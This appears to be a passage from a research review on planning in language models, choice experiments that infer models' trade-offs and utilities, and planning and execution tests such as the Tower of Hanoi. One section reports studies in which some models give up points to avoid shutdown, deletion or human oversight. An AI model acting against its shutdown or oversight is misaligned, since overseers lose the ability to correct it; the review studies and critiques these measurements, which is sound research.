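Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025, Anthropic reported on how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's researchers found activity for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it was considering rhymes in advance.

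When researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line about "a powerful habit" instead. The comparison with "like" also disappeared, so the planned ending had influenced the words that led up to it. In another test, the researchers added activity for "rabbit" or "green" while the model wrote 25 poems, and the line ended with the added word 70% of the time. But they found activity for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

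Hanna and Ameisen turned this into a stricter definition of planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it. They count a model as planning only if it does both, because a model could remember a rhyming sound and use it only at the end of the line.

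Hanna and Ameisen tested models from the Qwen-3 family with up to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to write "an" before "accountant", which requires it to represent the noun one word early. Only the largest model consistently succeeded. Suppressing its activity for the noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening that activity in smaller models corrected many of their errors. They also found planning in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where it is less plausible that the model simply learned the phrase as one unit, as it might have with "an accountant".

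The models planned less in couplets. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened a different rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the words it wrote before the new rhyme led up to that rhyme no better than the original words did. The model usually relied on a simpler mechanism, retrieving the sound from the first line near the end of the second. In a minority of couplets, it did prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

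In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model from one rhyme towards another, such as from "-ing" to "-ight", by adding the average difference in activity between lines with those endings. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. This alone doesn't show planning, because a model that only attends back to that word when producing the rhyme would also pick up the changed sound.

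In their second, more informative test, they removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to finish what was left. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones, so the earlier words in the line had made the rhyme more likely. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

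This seems to contradict the couplet results for Qwen-3, a family that both teams tested. But their tests differed, since Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer the model while it chose the final word. A model could also pass Maar and colleagues' test by preparing only in the last two or three words. Meaning may matter too, since steering towards "-ight" might make a model write about the sky, which makes "light" a likely ending without any reasoning back from the rhyme.

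Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show most clearly why a probe isn't enough evidence of planning. They could read the coming rhyme at the line break in large models from three families. They then replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, though that figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a plausible range of 48% to 78%. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept drawing on the rhyming word itself.

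Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. Planning at the line break, as Claude does, is therefore not typical of the open models. But Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their results show where a model stores the rhyme, not whether it chooses earlier words to lead up to that rhyme. A model could also plan from the rhyming word, without using the line break.

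### Plans or learned patterns

Learned patterns that link situations directly to good moves could also explain these results, without any lookahead. For example, a chess network could recognise a particular knight sacrifice as a familiar trick. That recognition depends on whether the rook can give checkmate on its future square, so patching that square would disrupt it as well. A probe would also find the third move, because that move is part of the trick.

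Some chess results fit this explanation less easily because the network seems to reuse the same parts. The heads that follow a rook's moves can do so in any position, and Cruz found that similar mechanisms handle different future steps. But a large enough collection of patterns might still share such parts.

One test of whether a network works out consequences or relies on whole patterns would be to leave a particular combination of moves out of the training data but keep each move in other combinations. Only a network that works out consequences should still solve puzzles with the missing combination. A second test would change the imagined outcome instead of damaging it. If researchers could make Leela represent the rook's future square as defended, Leela should abandon the sacrifice and choose the next-best move if it is planning. Jenner and colleagues mainly measured how much less likely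 the correct move became, which would also happen if they had broken a pattern.

The Sokoban agent comes closest to passing such tests. It trained on 10×10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40×40 level by making the filters that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. It can't have memorised routes for a board of that size. Each filter is a learned pattern that covers only a small piece of a route, and the network combines these pieces into routes that suit the level. Repeating small patterns in this way and discarding blocked routes amounts to a search.

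The evidence for language models is weaker. There is causal evidence that a model can choose "an" because of the noun it plans to write next, but that is planning only one word ahead. When writing couplets, some models prepare for the rhyme in advance, while others can rhyme by looking back at earlier text when the rhyme is due. The open models in these studies have at most 70 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, so larger models may plan further ahead.

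### How far ahead these plans reach

The Sokoban agent has the longest of these plans. Some of its path channels predict moves more than ten steps away, up to the end of the level. But in Sokoban the whole board is visible, the rules never change, and nothing moves unless the agent moves it. In chess, the evidence covers three moves in detail and up to seven in some positions.

On average, the rhyming word in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, their probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies alone. This doesn't rule out a plan for the general topic of a paragraph, which a probe for exact words would miss.

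Practical tasks, such as finding a diamond in Minecraft or repairing a program, can be far longer, and the agent often can't predict the results of its actions. The steps in these tasks aren't equivalent to chess moves or words, but none of the experiments found an internal plan of nearly that length. An agent could still complete such a task by making many short plans in turn, or by writing down a longer one.

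## Choice experiments on language models

Researchers can look for a plan inside a network, but the rate at which a language model trades one good for another is harder to find. The model normally has no value estimate to read out, so researchers offer it choices and infer the rate from its answers.

### Finding the switching point

The simplest experiment holds one payoff fixed and varies the other. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The model's stated goal is to get as many points as possible. In one version, the researchers tell the model that picking 3 also brings a moment of pain, with an intensity between 1 and 10. The model can avoid the pain by picking 2, but it then gets one point fewer.

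The researchers ask the question many times at each intensity $x$, and fit a logistic curve to the share of answers that take the 3 points:

$$P(\text{3 points}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x)}}$$

$\beta_0$ sets how often the model takes the points when the intensity is zero, and $\beta_1$ sets how quickly that changes as the intensity rises. The model takes the points half the time when $\beta_0+\beta_1x$ equals zero, so the switching point is $-\beta_0/\beta_1$. If $\beta_0$ is 6 and $\beta_1$ is −1.5, the model switches at an intensity of 4, where one point just makes up for the pain. It takes the points 95% of the time at an intensity of 2 and 5% of the time at 6.

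Keeling and colleagues tested nine models and collected 50 answers from each model for each version of the prompt. Some versions attached pleasure to picking 2 instead of pain to picking 3, and some described the intensity in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating" for pleasure. Without pain or pleasure, every model took the 3 points all 50 times.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each gave up points in at least one version of the experiment once the stated pain or pleasure was intense enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity, but almost always chose points over pleasure. Keeling and colleagues suggest that these fixed priorities come from training, since developers train models both to avoid harm and to pursue the user's stated goal. The researchers do not treat the experiment as a test of whether a model can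 feel anything.

Even the models that switched were inconsistent. Only Command R+ switched for both pain and pleasure on both scales, and it gave up a point to avoid "extremely intense" pain but not to avoid "excruciating" pain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up points to avoid pain but not to gain pleasure. The small model LLaMA-3.1-8b often picked 1, which earns fewer points than 2 without reducing the pain.

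The game also never puts more than one point at stake, so it can't distinguish a model with a real exchange rate between points and pain from one that simply switches near the middle of any scale. If picking 3 earned 10 points, only the first should accept more pain.

### How many models make a trade-off

In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck replaced pain and pleasure with six outcomes that could matter to an AI system. Five were threats: reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown and a chance of deletion. The sixth was free time. They tested eight models on each outcome, with 50 answers at each of 11 intensities from 0 to 10.

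| Result | Combinations of model and outcome, of 48 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant response to intensity | 23 | 47.9% |
| Switching point between 0 and 10 | 15 | 31.3% |
| Coherent pattern | 5 | 10.4% |
| No detectable trade-off | 26 | 54.2% |

These groups overlap. All five coherent combinations have a switching point on the scale, and every combination with such a point shows a significant response. The detailed results list 16 combinations with a switching point on the scale, although the paper's text gives 15. The last group contains the 25 combinations without a significant response, plus GPT-5 with reduced computing power, whose response was significant but tiny.

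The figure of 10.4% probably understates how many models respond to the amounts on offer. To count as coherent, a model's choices must never shift in the wrong direction between one intensity and the next. If a model takes the points 98% of the time at two neighbouring intensities, and gives 50 answers at each, the observed share will rise by chance about a third of the time, and the model will fail the test. Mikaelson and colleagues classed 17 combinations as weak trade-offs, but in five of these the share of answers choosing a given option still ranged from 0% to 100%.

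Some of the coherent patterns are not convincing trade-offs. Claude Opus 4.1 took the points only when there was no chance of deletion, as it would if avoiding deletion had strict priority over points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a 4 out of 10 chance of deletion for one extra point but refused 5 out of 10. It would be strange for a system that cares about deletion to accept that much risk for one point, and the result fits the suspicion that models switch near the middle of the scale. The only smooth pattern came from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the test of restricted capabilities, but the prompt for that test mistakenly described the ends of the scale as "no shutdown time" and the longest shutdown imaginable.

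A model that never switches isn't necessarily inconsistent either. The prompt sets the goal of maximising points, so it may just be following instructions. GPT-4o's response to shutdown is a clearer failure. Its fitted curve implies that it took the 3 points only about 10% of the time when they came with a shutdown of zero length. Such a shutdown gave it nothing to avoid, so it seems to have reacted to the mention of a shutdown.

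Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid shutdown only because it would stop them earning points later. They repeated the experiment but told the models that this was the final round, which should remove that reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed. GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, with its switching point falling from 7.34 to 3.82, although oversight doesn't threaten future points. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as partial support for the idea. But the slope only changed from −0.20 to −0.16, and the repeat used a fifth as many answers, so GPT-5's behaviour may not have changed.

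### Fitting a utility to many choices

A switching point compares only two goods. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) instead asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether one set of utilities could explain all the choices. The method is a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a noise level $\sigma$. The probability that the model picks outcome $i$ over outcome $j$ is

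$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and both have a noise level of 1, the model picks the better one 76% of the time. The utilities also give exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country the model treats as equal to one life in another. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models' values become more coherent as the models become more capable.

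A good fit to a fixed list of outcomes doesn't show that the same values extend to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether they do by making outcomes from the original list better or worse. A model that prefers a new park to a new library, and a better park to the first park, should also prefer the better park to the library. If it picks the library, its preferences are circular.

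The experiment used 100 outcomes, each in seven versions from worst to best. The model chose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 10 times with each option first. For each pairing of an outcome with an alternative, the model passed if it chose each version at least as often as every worse version.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
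| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Models of every size did better when allowed to reason before answering, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. The middle-sized model did best in both columns, which is evidence that coherence does not rise steadily with size, at least within this family.

A model fails the test if its choices contain one small reversal among the seven versions, even if they mostly follow the right order. But a model that rejects all seven in favour of the alternative passes, although it has shown no sensitivity to how good they are. This makes the scores hard to compare without knowing how often each model gave the same answer for all seven versions. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, judged whether the versions were in the right order, so the test partly measures agreement with that model.

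The setting in which a model is deployed can also change its choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model ranks countries differently in different settings, so an exchange rate between lives in two countries may hold only in the setting where it was measured.

The order of the options can also bias a model's choices. Experimenters usually ask each question in both orders and average the answers, as Ajayi and colleagues did. This removes the bias from the average but can hide it. A model that always picks the first option chooses each outcome 50% of the time, just like a model that is indifferent between the two.

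### What a hotel room is worth

Most real choices involve several goods at once. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Reusens, Goethals and colleagues asked models to book hotel rooms for a user. Each of 240 questions offered two rooms that could differ in view, floor, price and four other features. The researchers fitted a formula that adds a score for each feature and subtracts a score for the price. Dividing a feature's score by the score lost per dollar gives the model's willingness to pay for that feature. For example, if access to the hotel's club adds 2 to a room's score and every HK\$100 subtracts 0.4, club access is worth HK\$500.

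The researchers work out the weights from the choices, which is linear scalarisation in reverse. The table gives the results in Hong Kong dollars per night, with figures from an earlier study of hotel guests for comparison.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
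| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models put a positive value on every feature and preferred lower prices, and the formula explained Gemini-3.1-Pro's choices best. These models therefore pass a basic version of the test for a trade-off. Reusens and colleagues left out four smaller models whose choices fitted the formula poorly. The problems included always picking the first room and apparently preferring higher prices.

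The exact amounts are less reliable. Room prices ranged from HK\$1,600 to HK\$3,200, so no two rooms differed by more than HK\$1,600. Llama's values for club access and free cancellation are both above that, so they are extrapolated beyond any price difference it was offered.

The amounts also depended on the wording. When Reusens and colleagues cut the prompt's mention that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's value for club access fell from HK\$1,874 to HK\$864. They warn that sellers could influence AI travel assistants with longer descriptions. But some of the fall may be reasonable, because a club is worth less to a guest who doesn't know it includes breakfast. A fairer test would lengthen the description without adding benefits.

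Information about the user had even larger effects. After three examples in which the user had chosen the more expensive room, the value of club access rose 6- to 10-fold. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini-3.1-Pro's value for club access rose to HK\$92,562 a night. The figure is so high because the method divides by the weight on price, which is close to zero if the company pays. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always booked the cheaper room, so the researchers couldn't calculate any values.

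Most people would want an assistant to adapt in this way, although perhaps less drastically. But the adaptation makes it harder to interpret the numbers as the model's own values. The prompt asks the model to decide on a user's behalf, so its choices may reflect a guess about what such a user would want.

### Preferences copied from the prompt

Models can also adopt preferences from descriptions of what people chose. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with the same objective value. In one experiment, they told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show which currency people like more, because 12 is more than 11. The models still favoured the currency people had chosen, about as strongly as when the prompt described a real preference for it.

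The models weighed this copied preference against money. In the experiment with a real preference, they could take a safe sum in one currency or enter a lottery that paid 10 units of either currency with equal probability. The preferred currency affected the choices of 37.5% of the simulated participants when the safe sum was also 10 units, but only 17% when it was 5 units.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then studied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They offered models coin-toss bets with a possible gain of \$6 and a possible loss that varied between bets. If a model accepts a possible loss of \$4 but rejects one of \$5, it gives losses between $6/5$ and $6/4$ times as much weight as gains. The researchers used the midpoint, 1.35.

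Before Qwen answered, the prompt described an invented experiment in which people were either loss-averse or the opposite. Qwen's loss weight was 1.74 after the first description and about 0.93 after the second. Changing the number of participants in the experiment from 43 to 10,583 made almost no difference, although a small sample is much weaker evidence about people in general.

Abstracts of real papers had a similar effect on GPT-4o. Its loss weight was 1.09 without an abstract, 1.79 after one that reported strong loss aversion, and 1.04 after one that reported almost none. Qwen reacted much less, with loss weights of only 1.17 and 1.05 after the same two abstracts. Yechiam and Tarabeih point out that research on a bias may produce the same bias in models. But they had told the models to answer using only the information provided, so GPT-4o may have been following that instruction. The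 invented experiments are better evidence of copying because they came without it.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

A model may have stable preferences and still choose badly. If it picks the better of two options 73% of the time, that percentage alone can't show whether it has a strong preference but chooses carelessly, or a weak preference but chooses precisely.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated both parts together from many choices. The preference part assigns weights to the model's own earnings, its partner's earnings, the gap between them and the effect on the environment. A simplified version of the part that describes decisions is

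$$P(a) = (1-\epsilon)\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(a')}} + \frac{\epsilon}{n}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ under those weights, $\beta$ is how closely the model's choices follow these values, and $\epsilon$ is how often it picks at random among $n$ actions. The full version also allows for discounting, a tendency to repeat the last action, and a chance that the model looks only one step ahead.

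One study tested three recent open models with about 30 billion parameters each: Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. The models played three games with a partner whose rule they knew. In the first, players contribute to a shared benefit; in the second, they contribute to prevent a possible loss; and in the third, they draw on a resource that can run out. Each game lasted one to five rounds, with 500 scenarios that varied the payoffs, the partner's rule and other conditions.

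The first game shows how a choice can reveal the weights a player puts on its own and its partner's earnings. Suppose each token a player gives away returns 0.4 tokens to that player and 0.8 to the partner. A player who cares only about its own earnings should give nothing, because it loses 0.6 tokens for each one it gives. A player who cares equally about both players' earnings should give everything, because the pair gains 0.2 tokens each time.

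Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 separate choice tests, such as dividing money between themselves and another person. Ten were established tests, and the researchers designed the other five. Across these tests, all three models weighed their own and their partner's earnings about equally, but in the games they put almost no weight on their partner's. They also cared less about the environment in the games than their answers suggested.

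Poor planning can't fully explain this difference, because even in the last round of a game, when there is nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their answers in the separate tests predicted. The prompt's wording may contribute, since describing a game could encourage a model to play for its own payoff. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so they couldn't test this.

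A model's choices in one game were a better guide to its choices in another. Abels and colleagues gave the models 24 profiles, such as a person who cares only about the environment. They used the weights and decision habits estimated from one game to predict choices in another, without using the model's profile as an input. In most comparisons, these predictions were at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model followed its profile perfectly.

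The profiles worked better in some games than in others. When models were instructed to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment averaged 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss but only 0.42 in the game about a shared resource. A user who tells an agent what to value therefore can't assume that it will make the same trade-offs in every task.

### Do preferred outcomes change what a model does?

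In all these experiments, the model reveals its preferences by picking an option. If it really values an outcome, it might also work harder to achieve it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1.

They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. Some outcomes involved saving the lives of animals or of people from different countries and religions, and others concerned government policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, so by this standard the preferences were highly coherent.

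The models then wrote essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman promised in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote one version for an outcome it had ranked high and one for an outcome it had ranked low. Three other language models compared the two versions without seeing the promises. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt in the same way.

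| First version | Second version | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% |

Promising the models outcomes they preferred made no reliable difference to the quality of their work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Asking for more effort improved the work in 25 of them, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement. The models also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so the promised outcomes weren't too remote to affect their work.

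Zhou and Ackerman found that highly ranked outcomes didn't improve the work even compared with no outcome at all. This counts against the explanation that the low-ranked outcomes were often good enough to motivate effort too, since saving any lives is worth some effort. Developers may also train models to do every task equally well, whoever benefits. Such a model could have preferences that never affect its effort. That would be good for users, but the model's ranking of outcomes still wouldn't predict how well it works.

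Preferences may predict other kinds of behaviour better. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advice and refusals are choices between options, much like the choices used to measure the preferences.

The evidence suggests that many language models have learned to rank outcomes in an orderly way, and that some can balance several goods at rates that make economic sense. But these rates change with the wording, the supposed user and the type of task, so the models don't seem to apply one fixed scale everywhere. Developers can better predict how an agent will trade off goals in its work by observing it make similar decisions there, because its answers to hypothetical questions may follow a different rate.

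## Planning tests on language models

A language model can rank outcomes without being able to work out how to reach them. Planning tests give a model a starting situation and a goal, and check the actions it proposes. A model that fails may have chosen a bad plan, or chosen a good plan and made a mistake while carrying it out. Many of the best-known failures come from models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models do far better on at least one demanding test.

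### Is step-by-step reasoning greedy?

Most language-model agents work in a loop. They write some reasoning, take an action, read the result and start again. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that such an agent is greedy in the short-sighted sense. It gives each available action a local score $\hat u$, such as how plausible the action looks as a next step, and takes the one with the highest score:

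$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat u(s,a)$$

They prove three propositions about agents of this kind:

1. A greedy agent can lose any amount. Suppose the score puts left above right. In some environment, going left earns nothing, while going right leads to a reward of 1,000 (or any other number) one step later. The agent goes left.
2. Keeping more options open doesn't solve the problem. Beam search keeps several of the best-scoring partial plans instead of one. If it keeps eight, and nine worthless first actions score higher than the good one, it drops the good one before it reaches the reward.
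3. A short lookahead solves these cases. An agent that simulates what follows each action sees the reward and goes right.

The third proposition is weaker than it seems. The "one step" of lookahead in its proof covers two rewards, the one for the action itself and the one after it. The paper's appendix defines a depth of one as counting only the first. An agent with that depth would see zero reward for both options and fall back on its misleading score. The appendix also proves that lookahead of any fixed depth fails if the rewards lie just beyond it. In a task of 100 steps, an agent that looks three rewards ahead can miss 24 rewards that the best policy would collect.

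The argument's main weakness is its premise that the score need not reflect future return. The first proof takes a score as given and builds an environment in which that score is wrong. But an agent that greedily follows exact action values acts optimally, and in the example the exact value of going right is 1,000. So the proposition shows that misleading scores lead to bad choices, but it does not show that choosing one step at a time does. The comparison with lookahead is also uneven, because the lookahead agent gets the true rewards and transitions while the greedy agent gets only its score. A lookahead agent with a false model could lose just as much.

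Whether the argument applies to language models therefore depends on what their scores contain. Training that rewards final results, such as GRPO, makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to later success, so a model's preferences can imperfectly reflect future return. A model can also compare futures explicitly in a long chain of thought. If it writes that taking a pawn would lose its rook and retreating would save the rook, and then retreats because of what it wrote, it has planned. It still produces one token at a time, but each token depends on all the text before it, including the imagined outcomes.

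### Traps in a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues tested their argument on questions about a knowledge graph, which is a network of linked facts. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, an agent has to follow one link from the film to its director, then another from the director to a place of birth. The main experiments used LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The agent received a part of the graph guaranteed to contain a path to the answer, so missing information couldn't explain its failures.

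The researchers looked for traps among the possible first steps. A link was a trap if it had one of the highest local scores but led to a region from which the answer was much further away or out of reach. They compared four ways of choosing, the last of which, FLARE, is their own method:

| Measure | Best single step | Beam search | Two-step lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
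| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

FLARE searches a tree of possible futures, much as MuZero does. A language model proposes up to eight links at each point, the search simulates 16 futures of up to three steps, and a language model scores whole paths by comparing them. The agent follows whichever first link has the best average score, then searches again. The differences between the methods disappeared when the researchers forced every method to start with a correct link, and all of the methods failed when the forced first link was a trap.

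The trap rates partly result from how traps are defined, because a link counts as a trap only if the local score favours it. They also don't predict success very well. Beam search fell into more traps than single-step choice but answered more questions correctly.

The share of correct answers is better evidence. On ComplexWebQuestions, the hardest of the three sets, LLaMA 3.1 8B answered 46.9% correctly with single steps, 52.7% with two-step lookahead and 58.1% with FLARE. GPT-4o, a much more capable model from the same year, scored 58.2% with single steps, so search made up for almost the whole difference between the models. However, these results all used the Think-on-Graph framework to connect the model to the graph. Switching to another framework, Plan-on-Graph, raised the small model's score with single steps to 65.8%, a larger gain than FLARE produced.

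The horizons were also short, since questions in this set typically need two to four links. A search three steps deep therefore often covers the whole path. The experiment is good evidence that looking ahead helps, but it hardly tests planning over long horizons.

Wang and colleagues also used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which some mistakes are irreversible. An agent that reasoned before each action succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without any external search. The test had 200 tasks, so the last two results differ by less than one task. This counts against the paper's claim that better reasoning, whether from prompting or reinforcement learning, can't make up for missing search.

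### How small errors add up

A good plan isn't enough if the agent makes mistakes while following it. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the agent never corrects a mistake. A run of $t$ steps then has no errors with probability $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate how many steps an agent can take before its chance of an error-free run falls to $s$:

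$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps with even odds of no error | Chance of no error in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete ten times as many steps before failing, although the improvement looks tiny on a test of single steps. Correcting mistakes has a similar effect. An agent with 99% accuracy that notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes completes about as many steps as one with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none.

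### Carrying out a ready-made plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning, so that they could measure execution alone. They gave models a dictionary that maps common words to numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the prompt contains a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. The list of words is the plan, so the model never has to decide what to do next.

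The first tests used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which were told to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy would do this badly only if it got about 5% of steps wrong, so Qwen3-32B must have become less accurate as it went on.

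Sinha and colleagues found two causes of the decline by rewriting the earlier answers in the conversation and measuring accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the models still did worse than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Adding mistakes to those answers lowered accuracy further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost unaffected by length but still did worse after seeing mistakes. A likely reason is that models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more probable.

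Reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

A second test measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn while still getting at least 80% of the totals right. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, the formula would give an accuracy per step of 99.95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 99.99% for GPT-5, a difference that an ordinary test would hardly detect.

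These are 2025 models, and the task is easier than most long tasks in one respect. A model can add numbers in any order or in groups, so it doesn't have to work through steps that each depend on the last. The model can also go wrong only by making a slip, while an agent on a real task can choose between several correct plans.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

A dispute in 2025 was mainly about whether models fail at planning or at execution. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles without tools. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves.

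The models solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. Near that point they also started to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left in their budget. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

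Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The most damaging objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, so the test had marked models down for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, but they point out that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

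Lawsen also argued that the models ran into limits on the length of their answers. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 12-disk solution, but the models were already failing at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short, as one of them wrote that it would. Stopping early would leave the list of moves incomplete but wouldn't put a mistake in it, and with eight disks the first illegal or wrong move typically came at around move 40.

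When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could therefore produce the rule for solving the puzzle. But the program is a textbook exercise that was probably in their training data, so writing it doesn't require planning either.

Sinha and colleagues interpret the Hanoi results as failures of execution, which fits most of the evidence. The models followed the right pattern for dozens of moves before making a mistake, and if they already knew the algorithm, seeing it again couldn't help much. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

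River Crossing is better evidence of a failure to plan. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Hanoi puzzles of 31 moves almost every time, but it broke a rule after only about four moves in River Crossing. A failure that early is unlikely to come from accumulated slips. In this puzzle, the player has to check who would be left with whom and sometimes bring people back. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that its larger versions are rare on the web, so the models had less chance to learn a ready-made solution.

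### A million moves without an error

Later work showed that much of the difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi comes from asking for the whole solution at once. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes an intermediate design in which two models take turns proposing the next few moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) divides the task as finely as possible. Its system, MAKER, uses a separate call to a language model for each move and gives the model only the information it needs for that move. MAKER completed a 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

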